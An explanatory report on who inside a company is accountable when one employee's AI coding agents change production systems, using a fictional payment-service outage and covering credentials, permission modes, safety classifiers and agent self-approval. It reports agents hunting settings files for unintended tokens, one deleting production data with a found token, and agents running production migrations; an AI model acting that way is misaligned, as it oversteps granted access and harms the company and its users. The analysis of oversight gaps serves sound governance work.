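# Who is accountable inside a company when one employee's AI agents change production systems

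## The people and steps behind a production change

A production system is the live software that a company's customers use, together with its data and the machines it runs on. A change is any alteration to the system's code, settings, data or infrastructure, and companies keep making changes while customers are using the software. A bad change can stop payments or wipe out records, so company rules commonly require one person to make the change and another to check it. The company records both names so a manager can look up whom to ask if something breaks.

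AI agents complicate that arrangement. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task, for example by editing code or running commands. One employee, the operator, can start many agents and direct them all at once. The agents can write changes, review each other's changes and, with some products, approve them. This makes it hard to say who inside the company is accountable for a change that goes wrong, and harder still if you don't know how people make changes without agents.

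### One change, made by people

A fictional company has a payment service, the software that charges customers' cards. The service runs as 20 identical copies, each of which may hold up to 20 open connections to a shared database. At busy hours, every connection is in use and customers wait. Someone in customer support writes a ticket asking for a fix, and an engineer picks it up.

The engineer decides to raise the limit from 20 connections per copy to 40. That means editing one number in a settings file and submitting the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for checks and review. At Google, according to the company's book on its engineering practice, the author uploads the edit with a written description, and the review tool displays the "diff", the lines that differ from the existing code. *Critique*, the book's chapter on that tool by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, explains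 that the upload also starts automatic analysers. The author can read the results and fix small faults before a colleague reviews the edit.

Next the author picks one or more reviewers. They comment on the diff, and the author revises the change or replies, until the reviewers are satisfied. The approver is the person (or, in some set-ups, the program) whose recorded consent lets the change go ahead. At Google, another engineer must agree that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language must agree that the code follows its conventions. One reviewer often gives all three approvals. An author who is an owner and has the language training can supply the last two, but the first must always come from another engineer.

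For the payment service, it matters whether a peer or an owner reviews the change. A peer can confirm that the file is in order and that the new number has the described effect. An owner is more likely to remember that the database accepts at most 500 connections, while twenty copies of the service with 40 connections each could try to open 800. The diff shows only one number replacing another, so it doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose the owner remembers the database limit and asks for a limit of 24 per copy, or 480 in total. The engineer revises the change and gets the approval.

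The engineer then merges the change, which adds it to the company's main code. At Google, the automatic tests run again at this point, and a failure blocks the merge. Sadowski and colleagues note that in an emergency, an author can force a change through and have it reviewed afterwards. Deployment, which puts the code into production, is a separate step. Google's release tool packages a series of changes together, so whoever starts a deployment may be releasing the work of several colleagues. The engineer on call then watches for alarms and reverses the change if it does harm.

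Google says its reviews are more thorough than those at most other companies, so this is a fairly strict version. Elsewhere, a few gatekeepers may review everything, or each team may set its own rules. The basic steps are common enough to appear in official standards. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the change-control item from a catalogue of security requirements by NIST, the US standards institute. Under it, an organisation decides which types of change need control, reviews each proposal with security and privacy in mind, documents its decision, carries out approved changes, keeps records for a set period and monitors the activity.

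### The same change with ten agents

The engineer might instead run ten agents on ten tickets. One agent takes the ticket about slow payments and raises the connection limit from 20 to 40. A second agent reviews the pull request and reports no problems. The tests pass. The engineer clicks approve while the eight other agents work in other windows, and the company's tools merge and deploy the change. At the next busy hour, the payment service's twenty copies try to open more connections than the database accepts. The service fails for three hours, until the engineer on call restores the old limit.

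The engineer does not belong to the payments team, which owns the service, and nobody on that team saw the pull request. The agents work through service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people, so the author on record is the first agent's service account. The company requires one approval from someone other than the author, and the engineer's click met that requirement. A separate team chose the agent tools and set them up this way. An executive had earlier allowed agents to work on payment systems.

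### Cause, duty, accountability and liability

"Who was responsible for the outage?" is ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and Cane later divided one of them into attribution, accountability and liability in *Role Responsibility* (2016). An account of the payment failure needs to separate four meanings.

One question is what caused the outage. The first agent's edit did, combined with the database's limit and a busy hour. An investigator can establish this from the technical evidence without deciding whether anybody did wrong.

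Another kind of responsibility is the duty to prevent the failure, which comes with a role. Writing about public institutions, Cane argues that this kind of responsibility rests on authority and power, not on a person's physical or mental capacities. His point also applies quite well to companies. The head of the payments team never touched the change, but had a duty to keep the service running because the company had given them authority over it.

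Liability means having to pay for a loss or put it right. The company's contracts may require it to refund the shops whose sales it lost, even if no employee was careless. Conversely, an employee can lose a promotion over an outage for which the company owes no compensation.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but he allows the forum to be a single superior, so the definition fits an engineer whose manager wants to know what happened to the payment service.

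Under this definition, a possible consequence is enough, and the forum need not impose it. The consequence can be informal, such as damage to a reputation. If nobody could face any consequence, the exercise is only an exchange of information. This is true of many postmortems, the written reviews of an incident and its causes, in which the company promises in advance that nobody will suffer for what the review finds. Such a review may still be the best way to find the fault.

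Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and from the broader task of controlling conduct. A company could open its logs to every employee and still have no accountability, because no particular forum has to examine them and no particular person has to explain them. A technical block that keeps agents out of the payment database controls what they do, but it doesn't require anyone to explain their conduct. Accountability concerns past conduct, but people who expect to be questioned tend to adjust what they do beforehand.

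Bovens has individuals and organisations in mind as actors, and an agent does not seem to fit. It can generate an explanation of its edit on request, and the company can withdraw its access. But it is hard to see the withdrawal as a consequence that the agent faces, in the way an employee faces a warning. It looks more like removing a faulty part. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, similarly argues that agents can write and review code but that responsibility for the outcome stays with human engineers. This still leaves open which humans are responsible for a given change.

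### Five candidates

Inside the company there are five obvious people or teams to ask. In the example the same engineer fills two of the places.

| Candidate | Power over the change | Part in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Words the tasks, starts the agents and can stop them | The engineer gave ten agents ten tickets |
| Approver | Gives or refuses consent | The same engineer clicked approve |
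| System owner | Decides what the payment service needs and who must be consulted about it | The head of the payments team never saw the change |
| Team that runs the agent tools | Sets the agents' access and what counts as an approval | Let an operator approve the work of the operator's own agents |
| Responsible executive | Decides whether and where the company uses agents | Allowed agents to work on payment systems |

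The system owner and the approver come from ordinary change review. The other roles roughly match those in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that use agents. In that framework, leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity teams set the basic safeguards. Users follow the company's policy, attend training and report faults.

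IMDA offers this as an illustration, since companies differ, and it warns that the number of parties can diffuse accountability. Its case studies suggest that a company can settle many questions of accountability before anything fails. PwC Singapore has a system of agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and adequate human oversight, while a separate team builds the system and specialists check the drafts. This is an easier case than changing a setting on a live database, because a draft waits for a human reader. Dayos, a company that automates business software, made a different executive choice from the company in the example. Its IT agent resolves password requests but does not touch production deployments.

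With five candidates, a manager faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that it is difficult to work out who should account for which part. He describes four ways to assign accountability. The first is to hold the organisation itself accountable, which may satisfy a customer but doesn't settle who is accountable inside the company. The second starts at the top, where the executive answers to the outside world and then questions the people below, with each manager answering to a superior and questioning subordinates. The third holds any member answerable for the whole group, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in special circumstances such as small collegiate bodies. The fourth judges individuals by what each of them contributed.

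Bovens considers the last of these morally far more adequate for imposing sanctions. It is also the most demanding, because the forum needs a reliable account of who did what. For that account, companies have relied on the assumptions that a change has one author, that somebody independent checked it, and that the record of both is truthful. None of these assumptions clearly holds in the payment example.

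### What the record no longer settles

The pull request's author is a service account that belongs to an agent. The engineer passed the ticket along but never chose the number 40. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the published documentation of four coding agents and found that the products name authors differently. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is listed as the author of its code, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Devin's code appears under a bot's name. Claude Code posts its replies in review discussions under the user's own account and labels them in the text. Whether a person's name appears on a piece of work therefore depends partly on which product the company bought.

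In a position paper, Alenezi proposes that accountability should follow ownership of the outcome rather than authorship. The engineer delegates the first pass but remains responsible for the final review and the intent. This works best where one engineer looks after one system. In the example, the engineer owned the task and the payments team owned the service, so each could reasonably say that the outcome belonged to the other.

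It is even more doubtful that the change had an independent checker. Google defines code review as review by someone other than the author, and values it because a reviewer brings a view "unbiased by an author's perspective." The second agent worked for the same operator as the first, possibly on the same underlying model, and had no more information about the database's limit. The engineer counted as someone other than the author only because the listed author was a service account. On GitHub, the engineer's approval would not have counted. Farrag and Saber report that the platform stops a user who asks Copilot's cloud agent for a pull request from approving it, so that the usual approval rules still apply. Another vendor, Cursor, documents a product that can approve changes it rates as low-risk, up to a threshold that a person has set.

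A human reviewer from the payments team might have approved the new number without catching the mistake. Farrag and Saber cite a study at Microsoft in which only 14 per cent of 570 review comments concerned defects, and about twice as many concerned improvements to the code. But a second person would at least have had a duty to check the change, and a manager could have questioned that person afterwards.

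The record correctly lists the first agent's account as submitting the change, the second agent as reviewing it, and the engineer as approving it. Yet a manager who reads "approved" will probably suppose that someone considered whether the database could handle the load. According to Farrag and Saber, an approval shows that a party with authority performed an action which the platform stores as approval, but not what that party understood. In GitHub's documentation, they found no field for what an approver had assessed in the audit log, the system's record of who did what and when. They add that this gap is older than agents. The log would look the same whether the engineer had spent an hour checking the database's limits or had clicked without opening the file.

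## How an agent gets permission to change production

The payment service failed because an agent was able to get the number 40 into a settings file that the company would deploy. A language model by itself only generates text. The software around it turns some of that text into commands, such as an edit to a file or a request to delete a database. Whether a command takes effect depends largely on the credential sent with it: a password, key or token that proves identity and carries permissions.

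An agent can change production without holding a credential for the live system. In the payment example, the first agent's service account only needed to submit a pull request. The company's deployment tools then used their own credentials to put the new number into production. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, says that changes to build scripts and deployment files run automatically and with elevated privileges. An agent allowed to edit those files can have more power over production than its own permissions suggest.

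### Where the credentials come from

The simplest arrangement is to run the agent on the operator's own computer, where it uses whatever credentials are already there. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says in its security guidance for agents that developers name an AWS identity in a settings file, often their own administrator role or even a production role. The agent can then access everything that role can. The company gave the employee that access expecting them to use judgement, and the employee passed it on by starting the agent. Amazon attributed an outage of its Cost Explorer service, which involved its coding agent Kiro, to access that was broader than intended.

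Several people can narrow the access an agent inherits. The operator can pick a role with fewer permissions. The security team can attach a permission boundary to the role, so that the agent can do only what both allow. A central team can set a similar limit on a whole AWS account. But a boundary on the operator's everyday role also restricts the operator, so AWS recommends separate roles for agents.

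AWS has also tried to distinguish an agent's requests from its operator's. AWS says its managed connectors let agents use a company's existing permissions and label every request they pass on. A company can then write a rule that lets a developer delete stored files but refuses the same deletion if it carries the label. AWS acknowledges that a coding agent can usually run ordinary terminal commands too, and that a deletion sent that way carries no label. If the role the agent uses lacks permission to delete, the deletion fails either way.

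An agent that runs on company servers normally gets a service account or something equivalent. The team that sets up the servers chooses the permissions, and on AWS's hosting service those permissions apply to everything the agent does there, whichever ticket it is working on. The operator may never have seen these permissions. In the payment example, the team that ran the agent tools chose the permissions and could have kept the agents away from the payment service's settings. Such permissions also tend to grow. AWS notes that developers add new ones as an agent gets new tools and leave the old ones in place, so an agent that began with read-only access can end up able to delete. AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter.

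A company that writes its own agent can set permissions more precisely. Before each task, the program asks AWS for a temporary credential and attaches a policy that limits the role's permissions. AWS's sample code takes a role for working with data, attaches a read-only policy and gets a credential that lasts an hour. The credential can't delete records, even if the role can. The programmer decides how narrow the permissions are for each task, within the limits of the role. Someone using an off-the-shelf coding agent generally can't add this step inside the agent and has to choose a narrow role beforehand. The time limit protects much less than the read-only policy. According to AWS, an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so an hour of full access would be more than enough to erase a database.

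An agent can also find a credential that nobody meant it to have. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which an agent failed to authenticate partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings files for other tokens. Such a token gives the agent whatever access its original purpose required, which may have nothing to do with the agent's task. An agent at the software company PocketOS found one and used it to delete production data. The operator may not know the token exists, but whoever issues it can limit what it does, and whoever saves it can keep it in a protected store outside the project files, as OWASP advises.

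### Prompts, rules and modes

Coding agents also have controls on the operator's side that determine whether an action needs approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit a file, run a command or use the network. The operator then allows or refuses the action.

Answering prompts all day is tedious, so operators write rules. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an ask rule always triggers a prompt, and a deny rule blocks matching commands in every mode. Narrow allow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, are fairly safe, but many operators write much broader ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent allowed every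 command. Another 43 per cent allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can run other commands.

Operators can also turn the prompts off. Claude Code's bypass mode runs almost everything immediately. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines, but reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. On first use, Claude Code displays a dialog for the user to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. It stores the acceptance and skips the dialog in later sessions. An administrator can disable bypass mode for the whole company.

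The same engineer writes the task, starts the agent and approves its commands, so even if they read every approval prompt, a mistaken belief about the database goes uncorrected at all three steps. The prompts can protect the operator from an agent that strays from the task, but they do little to protect the company if the task was a bad idea or the operator doesn't know about the 500-connection limit.

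The operator can also loosen this control during a session. A keyboard shortcut changes the mode, and the prompt for a shell command may include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, which removes most further prompts. A permission prompt could satisfy a two-person rule only if it went to someone other than the operator.

### A second model as gatekeeper

Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Claude Code first applies the operator's rules, then allows file reads and most edits inside the project folder. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier, which is meant to block anything that goes beyond the operator's request or affects unfamiliar systems. Anthropic says the classifier treats only the project folder and its connected repositories as trusted by default, though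 a company can add others. By default, it also blocks production deployments, database migrations, granting access permissions and merging a pull request that no human has approved. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the operator for approval.

The operator can override many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history a command would overwrite. Some blocks, including the one on sending secrets outside the company, remain until the operator leaves auto mode or runs the command by hand. So auto mode also depends on one person's authority. The classifier checks whether the operator asked for an action, but is poorly placed to judge whether the operator should have. It also takes into account an instruction to wait for review before deploying, but Claude Code can lose that instruction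 when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises using a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

In Anthropic's engineering article, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In a later experiment, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89 per cent. Both results come from the vendor, and because the commands differed, the rise from 83 to 89 per cent doesn't show that the classifier improved. The experiment still gives a fairly strong reason to prefer auto mode to users approving commands inattentively. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

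Auto mode would probably not have prevented the payment outage. Claude Code lets an agent edit a settings file in the project folder without running the classifier, and it normally allows a pull request that matches the operator's request. The merge and the deployment happened outside the agent's session. Even if the classifier had checked the change, its input would have been mainly the operator's messages and the agent's commands, neither of which mentioned the database's limit.

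The documentation in November 2026 also allows an agent to push code directly to the repository's main branch, which the earlier engineering article listed as blocked. If a company automatically deploys whatever reaches that branch, the push deploys the code unless the repository's own protection rules stop it.

Anthropic changed Claude Code's default permission mode in stages. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as a trial for Team customers, Claude Code asked by default about every file change and shell command. In August, auto mode became the default on several plans. The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the default for Enterprise customers, but by November auto mode was also the default for Enterprise customers with a recent version of the software.

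| How someone uses Claude Code | Starting mode in September 2026 | Starting mode in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactively, on a Pro, Max or Team plan | Auto | Auto |
| Interactively, on an Enterprise plan or with an API key | Manual | Auto |
| Interactively, through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock | Manual | Auto |
| In unattended runs | Manual | Manual |

Nobody can answer a prompt during an unattended run, so in Manual mode Claude Code refuses any action that needs consent unless someone has arranged approval in advance. Organisations using Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, also start in Manual mode, though their staff can switch to auto mode.

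Administrators can set a different starting mode or remove auto mode. At a large company that had done neither, a software update changed how agents got permission, without any decision by the executive responsible for them. Anthropic promised to notify Enterprise administrators before the change. After such a notice, the team running the agent tools can fairly be asked to explain why it chose to leave the default in place.

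### Limiting what a mistake can reach

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. AWS suggests asking how much damage an agent could do if it acted outside its intended use. An agent that analyses storage costs needs to read information about the company's files. AWS warns that if the agent can also delete files, it might misclassify data in regular use as unneeded and delete it to save money.

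Companies also keep test environments, copies of a system that customers don't use. A test environment protects production only if the agent working there has no production credential, so OWASP advises companies to keep production credentials and deployment keys out of development environments. Anthropic's incident log includes an attempt to run migrations, changes to a database's structure, on a production database. The engineering article also warns of agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. An agent without a credential for the shared resource could make that mistake without doing harm.

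A test environment might have exposed the payment service's connection problem too, but only if it ran all 20 copies under busy-hour load. A test with two copies would have passed at 40 connections each.

Permission to take irreversible actions deserves the most caution. Restoring one number ended the payment outage, but nobody can restore a deleted database without a usable backup. AWS suggests that a company could let agents read, require approval for writes, and block all deletions.

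*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a system used by the team that runs Kiro's servers. When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts an agent, which searches logs and other records for the cause. The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts and posts its evidence on the ticket. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and within 14 minutes the agent had posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer then decided what to do.

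Somarouthu reports that 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls were reads and that the rest "can be gated", meaning held until they pass a further check. The figure comes from a vendor describing its own product. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a single write can cause an outage. Diagnosis is mostly reading anyway, but an agent sent to fix the payment service has to write something. The read-only access and the engineer's decision probably protect production more than the high proportion of reads does.

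### What a grant of permission settles

After an incident, a manager can often tell from the permission settings who controlled the agent's access. If the agent used the operator's administrator role, the operator should explain that choice, and the security team should explain why the role had no limit. If it used a service account, the manager should first question the team that set it up. This fits Cane's view that responsibility comes with authority. Whoever sets an agent's access is accountable for how broad it is, even if they never saw the ticket.

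Published rules tend to place more responsibility on one person. OWASP says every AI-generated change should have a human owner, and it holds the developer who accepts and commits the code responsible. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub's terms leave the owner of a machine account ultimately responsible for what the machine does. Under Cursor's terms, a user who enables automatic execution bears all its risks, including outages, and must have safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. But these terms divide responsibility between a vendor and its customer. A company that accepts them still has to decide whether to question the employee who turned the feature on, the administrator who left it available or the executive who allowed it.

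A working credential also doesn't show that anyone authorised its use. An agent that finds a token in a file can act with it but has no authority to do so. The agents in the payment example had both access and authority, but none of the decisions to grant them required anyone to consider whether the database could handle 800 connections.

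## Change approval and the two-person rule

The company in the payment example did require someone other than the author to approve every change, which could have made someone think about the database. Such a requirement is a common form of the two-person rule, under which nobody can complete a sensitive action without a second person's consent.

Companies apply the rule to production changes mainly to catch honest mistakes, such as doubling a connection limit without knowing how many connections the database accepts. It also makes fraud harder. An employee with sole control of the payment service could send refunds to a private bank account, but under the rule they would need a colleague to overlook the change or join in. The rule also limits what a thief can do with one employee's stolen login. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from the DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) research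 programme, describes a common regulatory version called segregation of duties, which aims to ensure that no individual controls a process from end to end.

A second party's approval offers little protection unless that party is independent of the author, competent to judge the change and able to refuse it. The kind of independence needed depends on the threat. Catching mistakes takes a reviewer with different knowledge or a different way of thinking, stopping fraud takes one with different interests, and stopping an intruder who has stolen an account takes one with a different credential. Two agents run by the same operator may read a diff a little differently, but a dishonest operator can instruct both, and an intruder who takes over the operator's account controls both.

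### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faulty changes. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, the first reviewer misses 200. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, the second misses 20 per cent of those 200, so 40 faulty changes, or 4 per cent of the total, get past both.

Reviewers often miss the same faults, though, because some faults are hard to see and because people and models learn from similar material. The correlation between their misses, r, measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer misses a share p of faults, the share that both miss is p² + r·p(1−p). The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to the correlation. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, both reviewers miss 12 per cent of faults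 (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12).

| Correlation (r) | Of the 200 faults the first reviewer misses, the second also misses | Share of all faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 88 | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 12% |
| 1 | 200 | 20% |

At a correlation of 1, the second review catches nothing new, however thorough it looks.

Inattention can do as much damage as correlation. A second reviewer who is fully independent but approves half the changes unread misses every fault in that half and 20 per cent of the faults in the other, which is 60 per cent overall. The pair then misses 20 per cent of that 60 per cent, which is again 12 per cent of all faults. A manager who counts only the faults that reach production can't tell whether the reviewers think too much alike or one of them isn't reading every change.

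### How far models share mistakes

The 20 per cent and the correlations above are illustrative, but researchers have begun to measure how often AI reviewers miss the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 short programs, tutorials and talk scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. In one pair of reviews, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 54, so the counts imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their misses.

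Adding a different model did help, with one review from each model finding 56.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by Claude. But both figures are the best among the combinations of runs that Song reports, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material rather than from using two different models. An automatic matching program decided which errors counted as found, and Song didn't check its decisions by hand. Even if they were all correct, each reviewer missed around 60 per cent of the errors, three times the rate in the illustration.

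Models are also worse at correcting errors in their own work. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 openly available models often failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct identical errors presented as someone else's. The average "blind spot" was 64.5 per cent. In Song's newer experiment, starting the review in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the code, gave too small a gain over reviewing in the same session to distinguish from chance.

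*Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tests whether AI models catch an easily overlooked fault in their own code. In the old version of Python, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2, while in the current version it gives 2.5. A program copied across unchanged can therefore run without an error and still return different numbers. Eleven models converted short pieces of old code, and each then judged its own conversions. Of 262 conversions that had silently changed the result in one of the categories designed to provoke this, the models endorsed 83 (31.7 per cent). Several models caught all of their own faults, and one caught none. Sometimes a model correctly described the difference between the two versions and still concluded that nothing had changed.

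Reddy and colleagues also compared which pieces of code each model got wrong and found an average correlation of 0.52 between models. This is close to the 0.5 in the table, but it measures mistakes in writing code, not reviewing it. It still gives some reason to expect a second model to struggle where the first did. Several of the models tested were small or old, and few companies would now choose them for this work.

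Newer models miss fewer faults, but they may also be more likely to miss the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. A company might still catch more faults with newer models. Two reviewers who each miss 5 per cent of faults, with a correlation of 0.8, jointly miss about 4 per cent, the same as two independent reviewers who each miss 20 per cent.

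Some of the overlap has little to do with the models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people had separately written programs to the same specification. Ron and colleagues used 48 programs written by agents and ran each on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. Still, having three different programs vote on each answer reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

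In the payment example, the ticket served as the specification but left out the database's limit. Any reviewer who sees only the ticket and the diff will therefore miss the fault, whichever company trained the model. For a fault like this, the correlation is effectively 1, and it falls only when a reviewer has information from another source.

The reviewer's competence matters too, because a reviewer different from the author can still make the work worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to two models and let a reviewer correct each answer without running it. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's answers, the share that were correct rose from 71.6 to 89.7 per cent. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's answers, the share fell from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent, because the reviewer broke more working programs than it repaired. An approver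 who can only consent or refuse wouldn't do this damage directly, but an author who accepts every suggested revision might introduce the same errors.

### When operators approve their own agents' changes

The engineer in the payment example approved work they had ordered themselves, so their approval rested on the same mistake about the database. A dishonest operator, or someone who had stolen the operator's account, could ask an agent for a fraudulent change and approve it a minute later. Self-approval therefore adds very little protection against any of the dangers the two-person rule is meant to prevent.

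GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent. When someone asks Copilot for a pull request, their approval doesn't count towards the required number. But if the company doesn't require approvals, the operator can still merge alone. GitHub's documentation doesn't extend the restriction to other vendors' agents that work through ordinary service accounts, such as the one in the payment example.

If an agent works through its operator's account, the operator is the author on record, and a platform that bars authors from approving their own changes will reject the operator's approval. Companies can misconfigure this safeguard. Palo Alto Networks' *Requestors allowed to self-approve pull requests on default branch* warns that if a repository requires only one reviewer and lets requesters approve their own pull requests, one person can satisfy the rule alone.

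SLSA, a security standard for the software supply chain, is stricter about who counts as one of the two people. At its fourth level, SLSA's *Source* requires two or more "trusted persons" to agree to every change on a protected branch, meaning a version of the code covered by enforced rules. They may be the uploader and a reviewer, or two different reviewers. *Source* defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation to propose and approve changes. If an agent uploads a change and its operator reviews it, only the operator is a trusted person, so the change still needs a second. If the operator is treated as the uploader instead, somebody else must review the change.

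SLSA allows a permanent exception for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside software components, provided that no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. Exempting a coding agent because one employee can't alter the vendor's software would allow the one-person changes that the fourth level is meant to prevent, since the employee's instructions largely determine what the agent writes.

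### When agents review and approve

Agents already review a good deal of one another's work. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found about 2.8 million pull requests by agents in public GitHub data from January 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 248,641 had at least one review by an AI product, and in 208,145 of those cases a reviewer was the same product as the author. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84 per cent of agents' pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review or were reviewed only by agents. Both studies cover public projects, where maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment, and companies may work differently. An agent's review can also consist only of comments, with a person still deciding whether to approve the change.

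Manji (2026), the technical lead of a three-person engineering team, gives a rare inside account in *Who Approved This?* of Bashi AI, a London start-up whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents. The team's rule required passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 October to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding automatic component updates, met both conditions. In 71 of them, however, the only valid approval came from an agent working through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of agent work. GitHub showed two people for these merges, although one agent had written at least some of the code and another had submitted the approval.

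Manji made some of the 71 approval decisions and had an agent submit them. Manji left the others to an agent, with instructions to look for faults. Manji kept no record of which were which, so a colleague could not tell from an approval whether a second person had considered the change.

In that case the agents used a person's account. Several vendors now offer products that approve changes under their own names. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The feature is off by default. A company can control it for the enterprise, for one organisation within it or for a single repository, and can limit it to chosen file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a human reviewer's. The announcement mentions no exclusion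 for pull requests that Copilot itself wrote. Unless another rule excludes those pull requests, Copilot's approval of them would count even though the operator's would not.

Cursor's product approves changes up to a chosen level of risk and lets a company add other conditions in plain language. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* says the product doesn't replace a full code review. It won't approve a change if Cursor's connected bug or security reviewers report findings that need human attention. It waits up to about eight minutes for those reviewers to finish and withholds approval if they don't. But if a reviewer never started on the latest version, the product decides without that reviewer's findings.

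A risk rating works only if the product correctly identifies dangerous changes, and the one in the payment example would be hard to identify. Another vendor's documentation, cubic's *Auto-approval*, lists small configuration edits among the changes that may not need a human reviewer, and infrastructure among those that do. Raising a connection limit from 20 to 40 fits both categories. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* recommends automatic approval only for low-risk changes, but the product must still identify which changes are low-risk.

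The payments team could deal with this in Cursor by putting a policy file in the payment service's folder that requires human review of changes to connection settings. The most specific policy overrides the general risk threshold. If a pull request relaxes the policy, Cursor applies the old policy to that pull request or requires human review. Only administrators can edit the approval settings on Enterprise plans, but every team member can edit them on Team plans, so an operator could raise the threshold and then have Cursor approve the work of the operator's own agents.

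When a company lets a program approve changes, people decide on the approval settings rather than on each change. It is fair to ask the person who set the threshold why it covered the payment service, but they probably can't explain why a particular change was safe, because they never saw it. Farrag and Saber point out that Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the code its product suggests, even when another Cursor product does the evaluating.

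Manji proposes a narrower arrangement for companies that want a person's judgement on every change. Agents get their own accounts and may comment on pull requests. The company lists only people as code owners, requires one of them to approve each change, and prevents agents from using the owners' accounts. The last condition is essential because an agent at Bashi AI could have given the approval required from the technical lead.

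### When a colleague approves without reading

A colleague on another team has a separate account and usually doesn't share the operator's motives. If they approve a change without reading it, they make no use of that independence. A manager can still question them afterwards, but they can say little more than that they didn't look.

Approvals vary widely in how carefully the reviewer has read the change. Manji asked the company's two other engineers whether they read and understood every changed line, on a scale of one to five. One answered three and the other four. The engineer who answered three had agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings before posting. When a branch update cancelled an approval without altering the change, approving again took "close to zero effort". That is reasonable if the engineer knows the change is the same, but the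 new approval looks like any other.

Both engineers said review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values, but added little when they only read the diff. One of them ran a test five times on their own computer and it failed three times, although it had passed in the company's automatic run. For the payment change, a useful review would have checked the database's limit.

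A reviewer needs to be able to stop a change as well as read it carefully. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could pass as valid when it wasn't. GitHub treated both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition needs to withhold approval until the author meets it. Whether reviewers can keep doing this as agents multiply the number of pull requests depends partly on workload. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* notes that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, while human review capacity hasn't grown.

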